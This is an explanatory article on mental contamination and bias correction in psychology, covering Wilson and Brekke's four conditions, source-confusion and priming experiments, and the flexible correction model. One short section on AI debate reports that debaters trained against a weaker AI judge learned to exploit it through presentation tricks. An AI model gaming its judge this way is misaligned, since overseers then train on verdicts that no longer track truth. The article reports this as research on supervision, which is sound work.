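# Mental contamination and the conditions for correcting a biased judgment

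## What are mental contamination and bias correction?

Mental contamination is an unwanted influence on what a person thinks, feels or does, caused by unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke defined the term this way in 1994. Bias correction is the deliberate attempt to undo such an influence. For example, someone who suspects that a first impression or a smooth speaker has swayed them may shift their judgment to compensate. Courts rely on this ability when they tell jurors to disregard something they have heard, and so does anyone who warns an audience that a message is meant to persuade. Clinical psychologists use "mental contamination" differently, to mean a persistent feeling of being dirty without having touched anything dirty. The systematic review *Disgust and Other Negative Emotions in the Relationship between Mental Contamination*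 is about this feeling.

### The definition

Mental contamination occurs when a person has an "unwanted judgment, emotion, or behavior because of mental processing that is unconscious or uncontrollable" (Wilson and Brekke, quoted in MacCoun, 1998, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*).

"Unwanted" here means unwanted by the person who has the judgment. A diner who enjoys a wine more because it was expensive may not mind that influence. A critic scoring the same wine would mind, so the price contaminates the critic's judgment but arguably not the diner's. The influence need only be unconscious or uncontrollable, so contamination can occur even when the person is aware of it. The critic may know that the price is having an effect and still be unable to taste the wine as if the price were unknown.

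Wilson and Brekke distinguished contamination from the more familiar mistake of not knowing a rule of inference or failing to apply it, such as confusing correlation with causation. Another example, which MacCoun discusses, is testing a hypothesis only where it ought to hold. Suppose someone wants to know whether environmental regulation reduces employment, and lists places with strict rules and high unemployment. A proper test would give equal weight to places with strict rules and low unemployment, and to places with lax rules and high unemployment. Once a colleague points this out, the person can collect the missing cases and redo the comparison. With contamination there is no such step to redo, because the critic already knows that price should not count, and knowing this does not stop the price from affecting the taste.

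The border between mental contamination and failure to use a better rule is not always sharp. MacCoun counts several well-known biases as contamination, including anchoring, in which a number that someone happens to see first pulls a later estimate towards it. He is less sure about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which he includes with a "perhaps". His caution seems right. The habit looks like a failure to use a better rule because a person can partly replace it by looking up the figures, but no one can control how easily examples come to mind.

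### Automatic processing and source confusion

Wilson and Brekke distinguished two kinds of contamination. One consists of the unwanted results of automatic processing. Once a person has learned a theory well enough, it automatically filters what they notice and shapes how they interpret new information. Priming works similarly. An idea that is already active in the mind influences the person's next judgment. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness typically rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would.

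The other kind is source confusion, in which a person remembers a piece of information, or has a feeling of familiarity, but forgets where it came from or confuses its source with another. MacCoun points out that this can be harmless or even welcome. A reader who remembers a scientific result loses nothing of value by forgetting the author's nationality, but forgetting that the method was doubtful is a problem.

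An experiment by Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Becoming Famous Overnight*, shows source confusion clearly. The researchers had 36 psychology students read names aloud at a computer, supposedly so that it could record how fast and accurately they pronounced them. None of the names were famous. They came from a telephone book and the researchers' acquaintances, and one was Sebastian Weisdorf. Twenty names appeared once and another twenty appeared four times.

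Before the fame test, the researchers reminded all the students that every name on the reading list was obscure. The students then saw names one at a time and pressed a key for "famous" or "not famous". Sixty of the names were mildly famous, such as the runner Roger Bannister and the architect Christopher Wren, whom many students would recognise without being able to say what they had done. Twelve students took the test immediately and twelve took it a day later. For these two groups, the test also included the forty names they had read and twenty new obscure ones. The remaining twelve students were a comparison group and saw none of the earlier names again.

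Having read a name makes it feel familiar, which makes a student more likely to call it famous. Because of the reminder, though, a student who remembers where they read the name can be certain that it is not famous. Familiarity and memory therefore have opposite effects, so if students call old names famous more often than new ones, conscious memory cannot be the reason. The table gives the share of names that students called famous.

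| When the students took the test | Obscure, new | Obscure, read once | Obscure, read four times | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 21% | 12% | 3% | 64% |
| A day later | 8% | 16% | 8% | 55% |

On the immediate test, the students recognised the names from the list and rejected them as not famous more readily than new names. But a day later, a name they had read once was twice as likely to pass for famous as one they had never seen. The name still felt familiar, but they no longer remembered why.

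The students tested a day later were also more cautious. They called fewer new names famous, and fewer of the truly famous ones. Jacoby and colleagues think this caution was probably meant to guard against mistaking old names for famous ones. If so, it did not work, because the students gave fewer "famous" answers overall but still called old names famous more often than new ones.

This is a small experiment. With twenty names in each category, 16% against 8% is about three names against fewer than two, averaged over twelve students. The statistics support the reversal between the two tests, but the rise from 12% to 16% for names read once is slight, and the researchers call the evidence for an absolute increase weak. Two further experiments in the same paper make the finding easier to believe and extend it.

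In one of them, 32 people read a longer list of 150 obscure names and took the fame test immediately. Only 15 of these old names appeared in the test, so checking one's memory of the list would have helped little. People who only judged fame called 38% of the old names famous and 32% of the new ones. People who also had to say whether each name had been on the list called 20% of the old names famous and 23% of the new ones, so the extra question removed the error. At least some of the people who only judged fame could presumably have traced the names to the list but did not think to try. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that using a memory and asking where it came from are separate acts, and that people often do only the one the task requires.

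In the last experiment, half the names on the reading list were famous, so the 16 participants could no longer judge whether a name was famous by remembering whether it had been on the list. The researchers explained this and asked them to ignore the list, but they still called 53% of the names from it famous, compared with 43% of new names. The gap was about the same for famous and obscure names. Participants did distinguish famous people from obscure ones better than in an earlier round with only new names, which Jacoby and colleagues attributed to relying less on familiarity and more on what they knew about the person. But they could know that the list influenced their judgments without knowing by how much. To remove its effect, they would have had to work out how familiar each name would have seemed without the list, and a single reading increases familiarity more for some names than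 for others.

### Why the person affected is badly placed to know

In the fame experiments, there is a right answer and the researchers know it, which is seldom true of ordinary judgments. Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, describe Ms. Green, a partner in a prestigious law firm who is interviewing candidates for a junior post, including Mr. Jones, a young African-American attorney. She dislikes him at once, finding him arrogant and not as brilliant as she wants. She decides that her impression is accurate and argues against hiring him at a meeting of the partners, but she still wonders whether his race influenced her impression.

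If she looks inward to find out whether race influenced her impression, she finds other reasons for it, such as that he was arrogant and not brilliant. These reasons may have produced her impression, but race may also have influenced the reasons themselves, because an expectation can affect how she hears an answer well before she weighs it. The same reply could strike her as assured from one candidate and arrogant from another. Wilson and colleagues say that people have no access to the "recipe" of their impressions, meaning that they know what their impression is but often have no idea how it formed.

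MacCoun, drawing on earlier work by Hastie and Rasinski, lists several ways to show that a judgment is biased without relying on introspection, but they are of little use to Ms. Green. One is to compare the judgment with the truth, but if the firm turns Mr. Jones down, she will never learn how good an associate he would have been. Another is to compare judges with each other. Her partners may well disagree with her about him, but that would show only that somebody is wrong, not who. The most convincing method is an experiment that changes only the feature that ought not to count, here the candidate's race, and checks whether the ratings change. This can reveal a bias across a group of interviewers, but Ms. Green met Mr. Jones only once, so it can't show whether her judgment of him was biased.

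So she has to act on a suspicion. If race did lower her opinion and she leaves it as it is, she wrongs him. If race played no part and she raises her opinion to be safe, she introduces an error into a judgment that race had not biased. Doubting oneself is only one in a series of conditions that Wilson and Brekke thought a person must meet to correct a bias successfully.

### The vocabulary of correction

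Psychologists have a few terms for what can happen next. Suppose a woman reads a list of words about kindness and then, in what she thinks is a separate task, rates how kind a stranger seems on a scale from 0 to 100. The stranger is the *target*, the thing she is judging. The words are the *context*, the surrounding material that may influence her judgment. Without the words, she would have rated the stranger 50.

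With the words fresh in her mind, she is inclined to say 62. Her judgment has shifted towards the context, which psychologists call *assimilation*. A judgment can also shift away from the context, which is called *contrast*. If she had read the life story of a saintly nurse, the stranger might have seemed rather cold by comparison and received a 40.

Now suppose she is about to say 62, realises that the words may have influenced her, and tries to remove their influence. This attempt is a *correction*, whether or not it succeeds. If she subtracts 12 points, she says 50 and removes the bias exactly. If she subtracts 5, she says 57, which is an *undercorrection* because 7 points of the bias remain. If she subtracts 20, she says 42, which is an *overcorrection* because her rating is now 8 points too low.

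In the remaining case, the words have no effect on her and she would have said 50 anyway, but she suspects they influenced her and takes off 12 points. Her answer is 38, and her correction causes the entire 12-point error. This is an *unnecessary correction*. To her, it feels the same as a correction that was needed. In both cases she notices a suspicious context and subtracts an amount that seems fair, based on her *naive theory* of the bias, which is her own belief about how such words affect people.

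The 50 in this example is the rating she would have given if she hadn't seen the kind words, which may not match how kind the stranger is. She cannot look this rating up. Experimenters estimate it by asking other people who never saw the words, so the estimate describes a group rather than any one person in it.

Overcorrection and contrast can also produce the same ratings. An experimenter who finds ratings below those of the comparison group cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the context pushed people's judgments away directly or whether people felt a pull towards it and corrected too much. The economics website Econlib (2010) reproduces a passage in which Wilson and Brekke give an example from priming studies. When people realise that an arbitrary event has made them think of kindness, the priming effect often reverses, and they rate the stranger as *less* kind than they normally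 would. In another passage on Econlib, Wilson and Brekke summarise experiments that warned people about a possible bias. In some the warning removed the bias, in others people adjusted too little or too much, and in some they did not adjust at all.

### AI debate

These terms also apply to AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short alternating statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge is human in the original proposal but may also be an AI model weaker than the debaters. The verdict can then serve as a training signal, so the systems learn to do more of whatever wins debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu,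 Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws. But exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it, and a judge may respond to other things, such as the length of a speech or the amount of jargon in it. A *manipulation* is a feature of presentation that affects the verdict but has no bearing on which answer is correct. A system trained on the verdicts of a judge who falls for a manipulation will learn to use it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wells and colleagues from the same year in which training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

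## What conditions must be met before a correction can succeed?

Wilson and Brekke's 1994 paper, *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, gives four conditions for getting rid of an unwanted influence. The person has to be aware of the unwanted process, be motivated to correct it, know the direction and size of the bias, and be able to adjust their response. Each condition depends on those before it, since people don't try to remove an influence they haven't noticed or work out the size of a bias they are happy to keep.

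Wilson and Brekke drew this chain of conditions as a flow chart, which Stafford (2016) later redrew in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*. The chart starts with an unwanted process already at work and has one yes-or-no question for each condition. If the answer to any question is "no", the judgment stays contaminated. The table lists the conditions in the same order and adds the error that tends to result when each one isn't met.

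| Condition | What failure looks like | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the unwanted process | The person takes a contaminated judgment for a sound one | No correction |
| Motivation to correct | The person suspects the influence but doesn't mind it, or thinks removing it isn't worth the effort | No correction |
| Awareness of direction and size | The person adjusts by the wrong amount, or the wrong way | Undercorrection, overcorrection, or a larger bias than before |
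| Ability to adjust | The person knows roughly what to do and can't do it | Undercorrection or no correction |

The chart begins with a real bias, so it leaves out unnecessary correction, which happens when people wrongly believe their judgment is biased.

### Awareness of the unwanted process

Wilson and colleagues attribute much of how we assess the world to a "vast, adaptive unconscious", whose biased impressions feel the same as its accurate ones. When Ms. Green, the law partner, finds Mr. Jones arrogant, he simply seems arrogant to her, whether or not his race contributed to that impression.

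People tend to treat not feeling biased as evidence that they are unbiased. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described several common biases to students and asked how susceptible they and the average American were to each. The students rated themselves as less susceptible. Students at a selective university might in fact be less biased than the average American, but two further surveys found the same pattern when people compared themselves with classmates in the same seminar and with other travellers at the same airport. These respondents could not all have been right, because the members of a group cannot, on average, be less biased than its average member.

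In a follow-up study, Pronin and her colleagues asked students to rate themselves against their peers on several personal qualities. Most people rate themselves above average on such scales. The researchers then had the students who had shown this tendency read a description of it and asked them how accurate their ratings had been. 63% said their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest. Only about a quarter conceded that they might have flattered themselves.

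Pronin's later explanation is that people judge others' bias by what those people do, but judge their own by looking inward for signs of it, and find none. If this is right, telling people to search their conscience harder will not help much, because they still won't find the bias by looking inward.

A warning can lead people to correct for a bias they have not noticed themselves. Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998), in *The smell of bias*, compared two kinds of warning in three studies with 333 students. They told some students outright that the context was biasing their judgment and asked them to correct for it. They told others to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them. Neither warning named the influence. Students given the outright warning corrected under all conditions. Those given the conditional warning corrected when the source of the bias was salient but not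 when it was subtle. This suggests that a conditional warning works only if people can detect the bias themselves.

The result is plausible, but the paper's first author, Diederik Stapel, invented data on a large scale. Three university committees examined all his publications. According to the University of Groningen (2012), they established fraud in 55 publications from his time in Groningen and Tilburg and found indications of fraud in 11 older ones, the earliest from 1996. Levelt (2013), who chaired the joint investigation, put the number of further suspect papers at ten. *The smell of bias* is not among the 55, because Stapel was still in Amsterdam in 1998, but it dates from the period of the older suspect papers and may be one of them.

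The absence of a finding against the experiment would not be very reassuring either. According to *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the final report by the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, the Drenth Committee examined 32 of Stapel's papers from 1994 to 1999 but could not check the published results because the data and questionnaires no longer existed. The experiment therefore deserves no weight of its own. A later paper by Maringer and Stapel (2009), on how awareness of a prime affects social judgments, deserves none either, because the committees had its data and found strong indications of fakery, including duplicated cases.

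Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh (1987) exposed people to trait words in one task and had them judge an ambiguous description of a person in another. People who could not recall the words shifted their judgments towards those traits, while people who could recall them shifted away. This fits the idea that people correct only for what they notice. However, the experimenters did not control who remembered the words, and people with good memories may differ in other ways too.

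*Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) treats detecting a bias as a problem of working out where a thought came from. It proposes that an influence is harder to notice, and contamination more likely, when the source of the influence resembles the source of the judgment itself. An idea that a person came up with unaided is harder to set aside than a word an experimenter has just read aloud, because the person can easily mistake the idea for their own reaction to the target.

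All of this work depends on priming, a field whose problems extend well beyond Stapel. The committees' report quotes an open email in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the field "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". In 2018 a group of laboratories led by McCarthy repeated a classic trait-priming experiment by Srull and Wyer and found almost no effect. The claim that people don't correct for what they haven't noticed is close to a truism and needs little experimental support. But how reliably they correct once they have noticed is an empirical question, and the priming studies are weaker evidence on it than they seemed in 1994.

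### Motivation to correct

A person can notice an influence on their judgment and not try to correct it. A diner may be content to enjoy a wine more because it is expensive, and a juror may think that evidence the court excluded is true and should count. Perhaps more often, the person would prefer an unbiased judgment, but not enough to make the effort.

Martin, Seta and Crelia (1990) tested whether correction depends on effort. They primed people with trait ideas and then asked for their impressions of an ambiguous person. In one experiment, some participants believed that they alone were responsible for their ratings, while others believed that the researchers would pool their ratings with those of a group, which tends to make people work less hard. The ratings of those who expected pooling shifted towards the primed idea, and the ratings of those who felt individually responsible shifted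 away from it. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the first group did not bother to correct, while the second was motivated to correct but did so too much.

Motivation also achieves little when people are unaware of the bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Offering payment for accuracy did not reduce the difference. The money presumably made people want a correct answer, but someone who doesn't realise that the wheel is affecting their estimate has no reason to try to correct for it.

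Wanting to be unbiased can also be confused with wanting to look unbiased. Ms. Green may raise her opinion of Mr. Jones because she thinks his race led her to misjudge him, or because she dislikes thinking of herself as biased. The second motive gives her a reason to raise her opinion whether or not his race affected it, and no particular reason to raise it by the right amount.

### Awareness of direction and size

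A person who has noticed the influence and wants to remove it still needs to know which way it pushed them. Suppose a woman would have rated a stranger's kindness at 50 but is inclined to say 62 after reading kind words. If she thinks the words made the stranger seem cold by comparison, she will add points instead of subtracting them. Adding 12 would bring her rating to 74 and double the error.

People can get the direction of a bias wrong because they can be badly mistaken about what influenced what. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a foreign accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Those who saw the cold version liked him less and found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more irritating, although he looked and sounded like the same man on both tapes.

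When asked, the students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected how they rated his accent and appearance. Many who saw the cold version believed instead that his irritating accent and looks had made them like him less. If one of them tried to be fair, she would decide that an accent shouldn't count against a teacher. She would then raise her overall rating of him, which the accent had not biased, and leave unchanged her rating of the accent, which her dislike had contaminated.

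To correct a judgment in the right direction, a person must know whether the context pulled it closer (assimilation) or pushed it away (contrast). Petty and Wegener (1993) point out in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* that earlier priming studies treated contrast as the product of effortful correction for assimilation. If contexts always pulled judgments closer, moving away from the context would at least be the right direction. But when a context has pushed a judgment away directly, as in the example of the saintly nurse, moving further away makes the bias worse.

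The size of a bias is even harder to judge than its direction. In the last of Jacoby's fame experiments, people knew the direction of the bias but could not remove it because they could not tell how large it was. People in that position rely on a naive theory, which may be accurate for some influences and useless for others.

### Ability to adjust

Whether a person can correct a bias depends on what it has affected. A wine critic who believes that a wine's price has added two points to its score can lower the score, but this doesn't change how much the critic enjoyed the wine. If the critic later orders wine for dinner without thinking about scores, that enjoyment may well influence the choice.

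Adjusting even a simple judgment takes mental effort, a point for which Wilson and Brekke relied on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* reproduces their discussion. Gilbert contrasted two accounts of belief. In the account he traced to Descartes, a person first understands a claim, such as "Jason is dishonest", and then decides whether to accept it. In the account he traced to Spinoza, understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and the person can only reject it afterwards. Given time and attention, both processes lead to the same belief. But someone too tired or busy to reach the second step would be undecided about Jason on Descartes' account and would think him dishonest on Spinoza's.

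Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested whether people withhold belief in a claim until they have assessed it. Participants read statements that supposedly defined words in the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star". Shortly after each statement, the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone then sounded, and the participant had to press a button. If people do withhold belief, this interruption should reduce accuracy equally for true and false statements. Participants who were not interrupted later identified 55% of both the true and the false statements correctly. After interruptions, they identified 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones. When participants failed to identify a false statement correctly, they tended to remember it as true.

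Another experiment, in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), comes closer to testing how people correct a judgment. Participants read two crime reports as the text moved across a screen, and were told that anything in red was false. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. Afterwards, everyone recommended a prison term for each offender.

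| False statements in the report | Readers with no other task | Readers watching for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Made the crime sound worse | 7.0 years | 11.2 years |
| Made the crime sound milder | 6.0 years | 5.8 years |

The false statements changed the prison sentence by one year among readers who could concentrate and by more than five among those who were distracted. Both groups could tell from the colour of the print exactly which statements to discount, but the distracted readers lacked the attention to act on this warning.

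People don't always believe a statement first and reject it later, as Gilbert's broader theory holds. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noted that readers learn almost nothing from knowing that many of the statements in the earlier work are false. Knowing that a monishna is not a star leaves open what it is, whereas a reader who knows that Jason is not honest has learned a good deal about him. When they used statements that were informative even when false, interrupting people no longer made them forget that the statements were false. Wilson and Brekke need only the narrower finding that discredited information sometimes still influences people who are distracted.

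Bet On It draws the economic conclusion that if rejecting a claim takes effort, people will do it only when being wrong would harm them enough, and the more effort it takes, the higher the stakes must be. Ability and motivation would then be more closely linked than the flow chart suggests, because a reader who finds a correction too much trouble when reading casually might manage it when the stakes are higher.

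Barrett, Tugade and Engle argue in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Dual-Process Theories of the Mind* that people with the same motivation and opportunity still differ in how well they can control their attention, so higher stakes won't make everyone equally able to do so. Psychologists measure this capacity with tasks such as remembering a list of words while doing sums between them. Barrett and colleagues also argue that controlling one's attention and feeling in control can each occur without the other. A person who has tried hard to put something out of mind therefore can't treat that effort as proof of success.

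Sometimes an attempt at correction backfires. Wegner (2009) gives the example of a cyclist who sees a rut in the road, resolves to avoid it, and steers straight into it. *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) explains such failures with the theory that controlling a thought takes two processes. One searches for the thoughts the person wants, and the other watches for the unwanted ones. The search needs more mental capacity, so it falters first when capacity runs short, while the watch for unwanted thoughts keeps bringing them to mind. A tired interviewer who tells herself not to think about a candidate's accent may end up thinking about it more than if she had not tried.

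### How the odds multiply

Four conditions that are each fairly easy to meet can still be hard to meet together. Take a purely hypothetical group of 1,000 people whose judgments are all biased. Suppose that 70% of them notice the influence, 80% of those who notice want to correct it, 60% of those who want to correct it get the direction and size about right, and 80% of those can make the adjustment. Then

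0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.27,

and about 269 people succeed. Another 440 make no correction, because they didn't notice or didn't care. A further 224 correct by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction, and 67 know what to do but can't manage it. If the rate at every step were 80%, 41% of the group would succeed. For 80% of the group to succeed, the rate at each step would have to be about 95%.

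Suppose a warning makes everyone in the group notice the bias, and the other rates stay the same. The number who succeed rises from 269 to 384, but the number who correct by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction also rises, from 224 to 320. The second increase is nearly as large as the first because the warning makes people aware of the bias without telling them its direction or size.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only because each one refers to people who have already met the earlier conditions, and experiments seldom measure such percentages. If the four figures came from separate studies of the general population, the answer would depend on how many people meet all four conditions. It could be as high as 60%, the rate for the hardest step, if everyone who meets that condition also meets the others, and could in principle be zero if people who meet one condition tend to miss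 another. Nobody has the data to say where real judgments fall between these limits, and the figure surely varies from one bias to the next.

### Is the chain too strict?

People may not need to know all this to correct well, because they can follow a rule of thumb. On the immediate fame test, Jacoby's students could reject any name they remembered from the list, without estimating how much familiarity the list had added. A critic who always takes two points off an expensive bottle may also do well without any insight into a particular tasting, if two points is about right.

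The objection is valid but limited. The students' rule worked because remembering the list was better evidence than familiarity, and it stopped working once they forgot the list. The critic's rule works only if someone has found out how price affects scores, for instance by having critics taste the same wines with and without the labels. The rule then accounts for the direction and size of the bias, so the critic doesn't need to know them. Wilson and Brekke's condition must still be met, but not necessarily by the person making the judgment.

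The chain describes what a person needs to remove a bias completely, but a rough correction can still improve a judgment. Someone who subtracts 5 points from a 12-point bias has failed by the standard of the flow chart, but is closer to the answer they would have given without the bias.

Wilson and Brekke conceded that in some studies awareness was enough. This is consistent with the other conditions being necessary, since people who learn of an obvious influence may already want to correct it, know roughly how large it is and find the adjustment easy. Econlib, which reproduces their summary of the studies, comments that economists would tend to see a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors don't all run in one direction. But such a mixture doesn't make any single judgment more accurate, and if people undercorrect for one influence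 and overcorrect for another, they are wrong about both in a predictable direction.

A bias can also seem to disappear in an experiment when it hasn't, because experimenters usually compare group averages. Suppose that 100 people would have rated the stranger at 50 but are inclined to say 62. After a warning, half of them change nothing and the other half subtract 24 points. The average is now 50, the same as in a comparison group that never saw the kind words, and the experimenter may well report that awareness removed the bias. Yet every rating is 12 points off, which only the spread of the individual ratings would reveal.

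## How do people decide which way and how far to correct?

People who suspect that something has influenced their judgment seldom know which way it pushed them or how far. In the 1990s, the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty proposed the flexible correction model, in which people rely instead on their naive theory of how such influences usually work. A customer who believes that a salesman's charm makes his goods look better than they are will lower her rating of them, while one who believes that charm makes her too suspicious of the goods will raise hers. According to this model, people correct for the bias that their naive theory describes, even if the real bias is smaller, runs the other way or doesn't exist.

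### The flexible correction model

To correct a judgment, a person must be motivated and able to look for biases, find a possible source of bias, have or come up with a theory of its direction and size, and be motivated and able to adjust the judgment to match that theory. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) set out these four conditions when they extended the model to persuasion.

The list resembles Wilson and Brekke's, which covers what people need to correct a bias successfully, including knowledge of its direction and size. Wegener and Petty instead listed what people need to make any correction at all. A false belief about the bias is enough for that, so their model also covers unnecessary corrections.

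A little notation makes the difference plain. Let J be the rating someone would have given without the context, b the shift that the context caused, and t the shift that the person believes it caused. If the person removes exactly what they believe is there, their final rating is

J + b − t.

In an unnecessary correction, such as the one that took the stranger's kindness rating from 50 to 38, b is zero and t is 12. The model doesn't require t to depend on b. The person may have worked out t from experience, taken it from common opinion or made it up on the spot.

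As with the wheel of fortune, wanting to be accurate is not enough to start this process. Petty and his colleagues had found something similar in an earlier experiment, in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in either a pleasant or a neutral mood. The pleasant mood made them like the product more, whether or not they had reason to think hard about it. When students thought little about the advertisement, the mood increased their liking directly, and when they thought hard, it did so by making their thoughts about the product more favourable.

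The model doesn't require people to reason this out in words. Petty, Wegener and White suggest that people usually need some awareness of the bias to make a new correction, but that the correction may become nearly automatic with practice. People may also be able to state a theory they hold but unable to report how they used it.

### Correcting for contrast

If people follow their naive theories, those who expect a context to push their judgment away from it should correct *towards* it, rather than away from it as was assumed in the earlier priming studies.

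Petty and Wegener first showed that people hold both kinds of theory, depending on the pairing of context and target. They then chose a context that people expected to produce contrast. According to Vaughn and Weary's description of this work in *Causal uncertainty and correction of judgments* (2003), people tend to believe that thinking about the weather in tropical holiday spots makes the weather in the American Midwest seem less desirable. Without an instruction to correct, the context did produce contrast. When the researchers asked people to correct for the influence of the holiday spots, without saying which way it ran, ratings of Midwestern weather moved back up towards the context. If correcting meant moving away from the context, the instruction should have lowered those ratings further.

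People can change their ratings without changing their opinions. Someone who has just been thinking about Hawaii may give Indianapolis a 3 because she is saving the top of the scale for Hawaii, and asking her to be fair may only change how she uses the scale. Petty and Wegener ran a third experiment to check for this and concluded that changes in how people used the scale did not explain the corrections.

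In further studies, published in 1995, Wegener and Petty kept the context the same and varied the target. People corrected in opposite directions for different targets, following their theories of how the context affected each one. For example, someone might think that picturing Hawaii makes the weather in Kansas City seem worse but makes a dull job in Honolulu seem better. To correct for this, she would raise her rating of the weather and lower her rating of the job.

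This result is harder to explain away than the 1993 result. If an instruction to be unbiased only made people kinder, more moderate, or keener to distance themselves from what they had just read, it should have shifted both judgments the same way relative to the context. Wegener and Petty also reported that people's theories often predicted both the direction and the size of their corrections.

### The speaker from the rival university

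Petty, Wegener and White extended the model from weather to persuasion. In their first experiment, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official who had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival institution. In one version he praised Ohio State's students as more engaged than Michigan's, and in the other he called them less mature. The participants then read his speech in favour of requiring final-year students to pass general exams to graduate. Some read strong arguments, such as that starting salaries had risen by more than $4,000 at places with such exams. Others read weak ones, such as that the exams motivated students by making them more anxious.

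Just before asking for their opinion of the exams, the researchers told half of the students not to let anything outside the speech, such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings. The second experiment repeated this procedure with 56 students and used only the strong arguments. The table shows how much the students favoured the exams. Scores in the first experiment are standardised, so 0 is about average, and those in the second can range from −16 to 16.

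| Experiment and instruction | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First, no instruction to correct | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| First, instruction to correct | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| Second, no instruction to correct | 10.57 | 7.21 |
| Second, instruction to correct | 9.29 | 11.64 |

Without the instruction, students favoured the exams more when they liked the speaker, but with it they leaned towards the exams more when they disliked him. In both experiments, most of the change came from students who had read the interview that made the speaker dislikable. Support for the likable speaker's proposal fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. Petty, Wegener and White suggest that the students may have thought the likable speaker influenced them less, or may have been more anxious not to be unfair to a man they disliked.

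The instruction did not make students more critical of the speech. Strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones by the same margin with or without the instruction, which the researchers take as evidence that removing a bias and examining an argument are different kinds of effort. This evidence is only moderately strong, because students received the instruction after they had finished reading, too late to read more carefully.

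The second experiment tested whether people who think hard about a message have already corrected for the speaker. Some students learned that the exams might start the following year and had to remember a single digit while they read. Others learned that the exams were ten years off and had to remember seven digits, which gave them less reason and less capacity to think. When they were not told to correct, the distracted students scored 12.14 for the likable speaker and 6.00 for the dislikable one. The attentive students scored 9.00 and 8.43, so they seemed almost unaffected by the speaker's likability.

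The attentive students' small gap has at least three possible explanations. They might have corrected for their feelings about the speaker, the arguments might have outweighed those feelings, or they might have considered his likability and dismissed it as irrelevant. If they had already corrected, a further instruction to correct should have changed their judgments little. But it changed them about as much as it changed the distracted students' judgments, and the attentive students ended up favouring the exams more when they disliked the speaker. In the notation above, b was close to zero but t was not.

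This is the clearest demonstration in the persuasion experiments that people correct for a bias they don't have, but it had only about seven students in each of eight groups. The researchers did not report a separate test of whether the reversal among attentive students was larger than chance would produce. They found that the instruction changed the effect of the speaker across all 56 students. They did not detect a difference between attentive and distracted students, but with so few people they could easily have missed a real one.

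The main sample was smaller than planned because, midway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State's, which had been undefeated, for the second year running. The speaker came from Michigan, so the defeat seemed likely to affect how students saw him, and it did. The researchers therefore analysed the later sessions separately. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated their effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker at 7.5 on average if they were tested before the match and 4.9 if they were tested afterwards. In the later group, the instruction to correct made no difference to students' opinions. People may not correct for a dislike that they think is justified, even when someone tells them to.

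Students' reports of effort were a poor guide to how much they corrected. Before the match, even students who had received no instruction said they had tried fairly hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker, averaging 6.9. Distracted students reported about as much effort as attentive ones, but only the distracted students showed a large gap between the two speakers.

### Rival models of correction

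Other psychologists explain correction without naive theories. In Leonard Martin's set/reset model, from 1986, someone who reads kind words and then meets a stranger ordinarily includes the idea of kindness in her impression of him. If she realises where the idea came from, she removes it, or "resets". But she can't easily tell which of her kind thoughts came from the words and which came from the stranger, so she is likely to remove some that came from him. He then seems colder than he would have if she hadn't read the words. On this account, people overcorrect because they confuse the sources of their thoughts, rather than because they estimate the bias wrongly.

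Schwarz and Bless (1992) proposed a broader account, the inclusion/exclusion model. It assumes that people judge a target by comparing their picture of it with a standard, and that they form both on the spot from what comes to mind. Information included in the picture of the target pulls the judgment toward it. Excluded information can push the judgment away, either because the picture loses something it would otherwise have contained, as in Martin's model, or because the information becomes part of the standard.

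Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, illustrate this with Richard Nixon, the American president who resigned over a scandal. If people think of Nixon when judging how trustworthy politicians are in general, they include him in their impression of the group, and politicians seem less trustworthy. If they are judging one particular politician, Newt Gingrich, they can't include Nixon in their impression because he is a different man. They can only use him as a standard of comparison, which makes Gingrich seem more trustworthy.

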